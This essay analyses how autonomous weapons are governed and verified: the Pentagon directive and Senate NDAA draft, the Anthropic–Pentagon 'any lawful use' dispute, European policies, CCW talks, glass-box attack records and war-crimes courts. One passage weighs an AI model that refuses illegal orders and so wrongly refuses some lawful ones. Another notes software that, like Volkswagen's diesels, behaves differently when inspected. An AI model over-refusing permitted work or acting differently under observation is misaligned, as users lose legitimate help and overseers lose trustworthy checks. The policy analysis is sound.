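### Why a directive is weaker than a law

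A directive is an internal Pentagon order. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 version, and her successors could replace it without a vote in Congress. People outside the department usually can't sue to enforce it.

If a defense secretary wants to field an armed robot next month without the senior review, the directive lets his deputy waive it. If a statute required the review and allowed no waiver, the secretary would need Congress to change the law, and an officer told to skip the review would have a clear legal reason to refuse.

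A statute can still be weak. Congress often writes waivers into its laws, the president's lawyers interpret those laws, and prosecutors have hardly ever enforced the Posse Comitatus Act. But a secretary who wants to remove a statutory safeguard at least has to persuade other people in public.

The Pentagon is expanding its use of autonomous weapons without waiting for Congress. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The mission statement Vincent quotes is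 about speed, cost and combat power, and doesn't mention legal limits.

According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under existing law, but the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The Senate would also have to confirm its four-star commander. The Army has ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year.

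### What the Senate committee approved

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft would write the directive's review process and its rule on human judgement into law. It would also add requirements that are more specific than the directive's central rule:

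- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, stop an attack and take manual control.
- The weapon must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The weapon must operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The record-keeping rule would give investigators much of what they need after a killing like the one on the farm road. The reports of near misses could help analysts estimate error rates, which are now very hard to find. But the draft relies on the Pentagon's testing office to check performance, and the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

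The draft also forbids using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. It also doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed them and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

None of this had become law by 17 November 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The committee had approved the bill 18 to 9, but an attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed in July. The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on 22 July.

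We can learn little from these votes about support for rules on autonomous weapons. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed the House bill because of Trump's war in Iran. Democratic senator Jack Reed co-wrote the bill that supplied most of the Senate text on autonomy, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

In November the two committees' staffs were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't enact it by 3 January 2027, the bills will expire and the next Congress will have to start again. But Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the rules would have a reasonable chance of returning in a new bill.

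### The dispute with Anthropic

While Congress debated, Anthropic tried to set limits through its contract by refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. According to Human Rights Watch, by "fully autonomous weapons" Anthropic meant weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement.

In his January memo, by contrast, Hegseth wrote that the department must use AI models free from company policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

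On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's two limits, and Hegseth directed that the company be designated a "supply chain risk". Governments normally use that label for suppliers whose products an enemy might sabotage or use for spying. OpenAI quickly signed a deal with the Pentagon and agreed to "any lawful use". That phrase alone doesn't show what other limits the contract contains.

By April, Anthropic had lost a contract worth $200 million and was facing a government blacklist and legal battles, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*. Those battles concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, so a ruling for either side wouldn't settle whether autonomous weapons are a good idea.

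Horowitz told Schneider that the quarrel was needless because the Pentagon wasn't proposing to run autonomous weapons on language models. He also thought Anthropic was probably right that language models aren't suited to that use. But he objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knows exactly what it covers.

Anthropic still had some reason to want a written limit. The January memo includes a project to develop AI agents for "battle management and decision support", from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to attacking it). Decision support leaves the choice to a person, but software that recommends targets could later be allowed to strike them itself.

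### Should a company or the government decide?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company, so a few executives shouldn't be able to keep a weapon from the army if Congress allows it. A company could also change its terms during a war, and soldiers' software might then stop helping them.

A supplier can answer that it knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. If a language model often mistakes civilians for fighters, its maker has good reason not to sell it for choosing targets. Refusing to sell also doesn't amount to governing the country, because the government can buy from another company, as it did in the OpenAI deal.

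That deal also shows why suppliers' limits are a poor safeguard for the public, since one company's limit achieves little if a competitor will sell without it. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon can replace Congress here, because voters never approved Anthropic's policy and Hegseth's memo is only one official's order.

It would make most sense for Congress to set the limits on weapons and for companies to remain free to decline work that their products can't do reliably. Companies should state what that work is before signing a contract, so that no commander depends on a tool its maker may withdraw. If a company declines, the government can buy from another. Blacklisting the company goes further and discourages other suppliers from being honest about what their products can't do.

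### What "any lawful use" secures

"Any lawful use" sounds like a guarantee that the military will obey the law. But the military must do that anyway, so the main effect of the phrase is to prevent the supplier from adding limits of its own. Some examples show the difference:

| Use of a supplier's AI | Under "any lawful use" | Under Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|
| A drone chooses its own targets in a war, after a full senior review | Allowed | Refused |
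| The same drone goes to war after the deputy secretary has waived the review | Allowed, if its use complies with the law of armed conflict | Refused |
| An agency carries out mass surveillance of Americans that government lawyers have approved | Allowed in practice, unless a court or Congress stops it | Refused |
| An officer asks for a plan to kill prisoners, which soldiers will carry out | Forbidden | Outside the two limits, though still illegal |

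The first two uses are lawful because no American statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The contract's protection can also weaken without an amendment. Hegseth has complained about "stupid" rules of engagement, and if he loosens them, "any lawful use" will permit more, even though the law hasn't changed.

The third use depends on who interprets the law. If the Justice Department decides that a surveillance programme is legal and the supplier's lawyers disagree, the military will follow the department's opinion. The supplier could sue or refuse to renew the contract, but a court might take years to decide, and the surveillance would continue in the meantime. A contract could send such disputes to an independent panel, but a government that insists on "any lawful use" would probably resist giving outsiders that power.

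In the fourth example, both sides agree that the use is illegal, but the supplier may never hear of it. The software may run on a secret network, and many government contracts require AI companies to keep no data. The supplier then can't enforce its right under the contract, because it has no evidence of a breach.

Anthropic's limits have the same weakness. A ban on a named use is easier to interpret than "lawful use", but the company still has to know what the military is doing. Inspectors with security clearances could solve part of this problem if they had access to reliable records like those in the Senate draft. They would have to be independent of the officials they were checking.

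A supplier could also train its model to refuse illegal requests, which would work even on a network the supplier can't observe. In principle this is compatible with "any lawful use", since refusing an illegal order doesn't limit any lawful one. But a model that refuses illegal orders will also refuse some lawful ones by mistake, as the earlier arithmetic showed. The Pentagon could reasonably complain that those mistakes restrict lawful use, and a supplier eager to keep its contract might respond by making the model refuse fewer orders overall, including illegal ones.

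### Britain, France and the EU

Other governments have published similar rules. Britain's 2022 defence AI policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon or setting its operating limits beforehand. Like the American directive, the policy allows considerable autonomy and is not a statute.

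France rejects lethal weapons that could set or change their own mission without human approval, but accepts partly autonomous ones that stay within limits a commander has set. A robot soldier that received a general order and decided how to carry it out might belong to either category, depending on how much it could change the plan.

Ukraine bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, according to the drone maker Kokhanovskyy. If that is right, Ukraine has the strictest rule of the three. But a wartime ban may not last if the army comes to need the weapons it prohibits.

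The EU's AI Act sets detailed rules for risky civilian AI, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company makes them. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the Act could apply if a police force used a military robot on a city street. National rules and the law of armed conflict would govern the robot on the battlefield.

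No new treaty is imminent. A conference in Geneva in November 2026 agreed only to continue work for two more years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

### Must the machine refuse an illegal order?

None of these rules requires a machine to refuse an illegal order. The closest provision in the American directive requires a weapon to stop, or get more input, if it can't keep an attack within the intended time, area and other limits. But those limits depend on what the commander and operator intend, which may be illegal.

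If a commander ordered a robot to shoot the prisoners in a fenced yard before noon, the robot could meet the requirement by staying inside the yard, finishing on time and hitting exactly the people he wanted shot. The commander would be committing a war crime and breaking the directive's rule that he obey the law of war. But the massacre wouldn't count as an "unintended engagement", the kind of failure the directive is meant to prevent, because he intended it.

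The Senate draft comes closer, because it would require the weapon to comply with international law. A court might read this as a duty to build in refusals, although the draft doesn't mention them. The draft would also require that a person be able to take manual control, so an officer could probably override the robot and fire anyway.

The British and French policies likewise rely on human control, which protects against a machine that misjudges a target but not against a commander who wants an unlawful attack. Anthropic's limits apply to whole categories of use, and the phrase "any lawful use" leaves the user to judge what is lawful. The Pentagon is allowed to build a robot that refuses illegal orders, but no American rule now in force requires it to.

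## Could other states or an international body check compliance?

Other states and international bodies can check some of what a state does with its autonomous weapons, but mostly after an attack and usually only if that state cooperates. No treaty gives foreign inspectors access to a weapon's targeting software, and talks in Geneva in 2026 didn't produce such a treaty. An international body would also deal mainly with the law of armed conflict. A robot's violation of the Fourth Amendment in Chicago, for example, would still be a matter for American courts.

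### Why missiles are easier to inspect than software

A drone's autonomy may have no visible sign, because a pilot or a program can use the same airframe, camera and explosive. Missiles, by contrast, are large, and inspectors can count them. The New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, let American and Russian officials visit each other's bases and check how many warheads a chosen missile carried. At a chemical plant, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can compare the declared stocks with what is in the tanks and take samples.

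Two arms-control researchers, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, made the first detailed proposal for checking a ban on autonomous weapons. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), they write that making a remotely controlled weapon autonomous could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". Inspectors could in principle read the software, but armies would object because its target profiles would show an enemy what to disguise. Even if the inspectors found nothing, the army could install an autonomous version the next day.

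A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and the points under a wing where weapons attach (Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*). But Altmann accepts that it is too late for such a ban, because around 40 countries already own armed drones.

Gubrud and Altmann also argued that a state couldn't easily hide a serious programme, because powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing in autonomous mode. That still seems right for a swarm of several hundred aircraft, but it is less convincing for a small quadcopter, which a company can test in a barn or, as in Ukraine, at the front.

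### What each method could catch

| Method | Cheating it could catch | Secrets it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of weapon types | A state fields a type that it left off its list | Types, sizes and perhaps numbers |
| Exchange of weapons-review practice | A state claims to review weapons but has no working procedure | Testing standards, but little about any one weapon |
| Observed demonstrations | A weapon can't do what its owner claims, such as stop on command | Speed, sensor range and some tactics |
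| Sealed attack records | Someone edits a record after an attack, or a weapon fires before any human command | The timing of attacks, and the contents of any record the state opens |
| Fact-finding missions | A state lies about what it hit | Little, unless the state also opens its files |

European states have long exchanged photographs and technical data on their tanks and other heavy weapons, and Altmann proposes extending the exchange to remotely controlled weapons. Other governments could check these declarations against satellite images and battlefield wreckage. But a drone correctly declared as remotely piloted could still have a hidden autonomous mode.

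Exchanging review practices would be the least intrusive method. States could tell each other how many trials their lawyers require and which software changes lead to a new review. This would help countries that have never reviewed an autonomous weapon, but it wouldn't show that a state had followed its own procedure for a particular drone.

Foreign observers at a demonstration would learn more, but only about the software running that day, and it might behave differently in service. Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran cleanly during it, then polluted far more on the road. The company sold about 11 million of them before regulators exposed the deception in 2015. Observers could record the fingerprint of the software they saw and later use attestation to check that drones in service run the same software, but they would have to trust a security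 chip that belonged to the state they were checking.

### Opening the record after an attack

Gubrud and Altmann's main idea was to check what a weapon had done instead of trying to prove what it could do. They assumed a treaty that banned most autonomous weapons and required a person to order each attack by a remotely controlled weapon.

Under their scheme, the operator's console would record the images the operator saw, the commands he gave, codes identifying him and his commander, and a video of his hands on the controls. A device with a publicly known design, which they call a "glass box", would calculate the record's hash and add the time of the command. The console would then send the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which would separately record when the weapon fired. The state would keep the full record, while an international organisation would collect the hashes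 during inspections.

Suppose a drone hits a minibus and the victims' government claims that no human chose the target. The organisation asks for the record and checks it against the stored hash. If the record is unaltered and shows a command at 14:02:07 and a shot at 14:02:09, a person could have ordered the attack. A shot at 14:02:06 would have come before the command, so the command couldn't have caused it.

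In Altmann's 2024 version, the organisation would wait for months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the record no longer helps the enemy. It could check attacks at random or in response to suspicions, for example when a force reacts faster than people can, or when a swarm splits into more groups than the state has operators to control. If software chose the target in 1 per cent of a state's recorded attacks, and each record showed this, checking 300 at random would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such attack (1 − 0.99^300). If software chose the target in only one attack in a thousand, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent.

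These figures assume that the state records every attack. A state could cheat by using unregistered drones with no glass box. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose adding routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases, and relying on national intelligence agencies to notice large violations. A state could also have an operator approve whatever the software suggests. The record would then contain a real human command, although the video might show that the operator approved targets too quickly to have assessed them, for example forty in two minutes.

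Jamming is a harder problem, because the hash on the weapon is meant to prove that the weapon and its console were in contact. A drone that loses its link at the wrong moment will look like one that attacked by itself. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann proposes sending the data to the console just before impact, but that also needs a link. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still have to study cheating systematically and work out rules for such weapons.

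The scheme would also have to change if states keep autonomous weapons and only promise to use them lawfully. It could then cover the commander's decision before launch. A state would deposit the hash of a file listing the approved area, hours, target types and software version. If the weapon later killed a family, the commander couldn't claim she had approved a smaller area. This would work even if jamming cut the link to the weapon, because the state would already have deposited the hash. The state might try to deposit hashes of several files for one mission and later reveal the most convenient file, so the organisation should accept only one hash per weapon for each mission.

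A thief could learn from the times of the deposits how often a state attacks, though nothing useful from the hashes themselves. If deposits were made before launch, the enemy might even learn of an attack in advance. A neutral holder with good security would be essential.

The scheme needs little new technology, since armies already record remotely controlled attacks. Altmann suggests that states could start voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. A state would have some reason to join if it expected false accusations, but not if it expected true ones.

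### What the experts agreed in September

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The CCW's group of governmental experts adopted a report dated 4 September 2026. The report isn't binding, but it contains "elements of an instrument" that states could later turn into a treaty or something weaker.

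Paragraph 25, as quoted by EJIL: Talk!, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by an operator. Before the group adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. A United Nations transcript shows that the group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. A drone that pilots normally fly would therefore count if it also had an autonomous mode. This closes an obvious loophole, but inspectors can't see whether a system has a hidden autonomous capability.

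The weapon may also be spread across several machines. One drone's camera might find a target, a computer elsewhere confirm it, and a second drone strike. EJIL: Talk! points out that the combination could change with the circumstances, so it might not be possible to list the parts in advance. A declaration that counted only drones would miss much of such a system.

In den Bosch told delegates the following week that the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise both. His speech appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. But Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that this creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct control. It also understood the text to let a machine act within mission limits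 that a person had authorised beforehand. On that reading, a commander could comply by setting limits before launch, much as under the American directive. Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

According to Human Rights Watch, the final text omits four terms from earlier drafts that matter a great deal for checking compliance: predictability (a user can foresee how the weapon will behave), reliability (it consistently works as intended), explainability (people can find out why it chose a target) and traceability (someone can reconstruct its decisions afterwards). The group says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

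In den Bosch had explained on 3 September that one paragraph contained terms that some delegations considered unclear and not agreed in the law of armed conflict. The transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), doesn't record which terms he meant. If the objection concerned explainability, it has some merit, because "explainable" could describe a weapon that keeps a short log or one whose entire neural network people understand. But the group could have defined the word. Armenia still welcomed the draft's safeguards on reliability at the same meeting, so at least some of the cuts came in the last two days.

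According to in den Bosch, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. This partly preserves predictability. Losing traceability is worse for outsiders, because a state could accept the rest of the text and still field a drone that keeps no record of its attacks.

Other cuts narrowed the text's scope. The final version no longer mentions design and development, the stages at which engineers can build in records and limits. It covers only the law of armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. It therefore leaves out human rights law, which would matter most if a government used robots against its own people. In den Bosch had also deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters, because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and using "should" instead might have weakened existing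 duties.

His summary for delegates included measures on responsibility and accountability, but he mentioned no inspectors, declarations or shared attack records. Türkiye added that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

### The November conference

The convention's members met from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. A majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Early on 21 November, the members settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

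*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold supports a treaty, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* supports part of this account, reporting that some delegations refused the word "negotiate".

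The new mandate leaves the instrument's legal status undecided. A group of experts will develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

Around 100 states support a treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, and want common rules before autonomous weapons become an ordinary part of warfare. Austria warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and said another round of discussion wouldn't settle the remaining disputes. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners say widespread use could erode accountability for unlawful killings.

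Russia argues that the law of armed conflict already applies in full and that nobody has given a convincing reason for new restrictions. It also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. It accepts that people must control them, but wants each state to decide how. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules. But its delegation seems to have been more willing to compromise. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing the Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but credited American delegates with seeking consensus.

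Existing law applies, as Russia says, but if each state decides what human control means, outsiders have no common standard for checking compliance. A treaty could set one, but without records or inspections, outsiders would still have to take each state's word. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states generally respect some bans that have no compliance measures, including the ban on blinding lasers. That is only mildly encouraging, because armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, and they badly want drones that work under jamming.

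Any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008, but Russia and the United States probably wouldn't join. States can also leave a treaty after joining it. Five European countries that border Russia have withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines since late 2025.

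### What outsiders can do without a new treaty

Independent investigators can already establish a good deal about an attack. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, the research group Bellingcat used photographs and videos posted online to trace the launcher to a Russian brigade. Investigators could use similar methods to show where an autonomous drone struck, what type of drone it was and whether civilians were nearby.

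Showing who or what chose the target is much harder. Anews notes that public information often doesn't settle how far people were involved in an attack. A video of a drone diving onto a car looks the same whether a pilot or a program is steering. Wreckage can help. In the Zaporizhzhia attack, the finding that the drone had no link to an operator was good evidence that no one was controlling it at the end. But investigators who find a working radio can't conclude that a person used it.

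Another obstacle is that official fact-finders often need consent. Additional Protocol I provides for a standing International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. After the American attack on the Kunduz hospital in 2015, Médecins Sans Frontières asked the commission to investigate. The commission offered its services, but neither the United States nor Afghanistan agreed. It conducted its first investigation in 2017, after a vehicle carrying international monitors hit a mine in eastern Ukraine. Its experts identified the type of mine and concluded that laying it on a road used by civilians was unlawful, but their task didn't include identifying who had laid it.

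Foreign courts can go further and convict people. In 2022 a Dutch court found three men guilty of murder for their part in shooting down MH17. They may have thought the aircraft was military, but the court held that this didn't excuse them because they had no combatant privilege. A regular soldier who made the same mistake with an autonomous weapon would have a much stronger defence. The three men were also tried in their absence and remained beyond the court's reach. Prosecutors never had enough evidence to charge the crew that fired the missile.

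Some countries let their courts try war crimes and crimes against humanity committed anywhere. Germany used such a law in 2022 to convict Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence officer, of crimes against humanity. But he had moved to Germany, where witnesses against him also lived. A drone commander who stays at home is less likely to face such a trial, and serving heads of state and government are generally immune from foreign prosecution.

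The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try individuals for war crimes if they are nationals of a member state or commit the crime on a member's territory. The United States, Russia and Israel aren't members. The court can still investigate Russian attacks in Ukraine, and in 2024 it issued arrest warrants for two senior Russian commanders over missile strikes on the electricity network. The court has no police force and doesn't hold trials without the accused, so a state would have to arrest the commanders before they could be tried. Ukraine joined the court in 2025 but declared that for seven years it wouldn't accept jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals.

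Even with a suspect in custody, most mistakes by autonomous weapons would probably not lead to a conviction. The ICC's founding treaty generally requires intent and knowledge, and it makes a disproportionate attack a crime only if the attacker knew that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". In the Zaporizhzhia case, a prosecutor would need to prove what the people who chose the petrol station knew about it, and the best evidence of that is probably in Russian military files.
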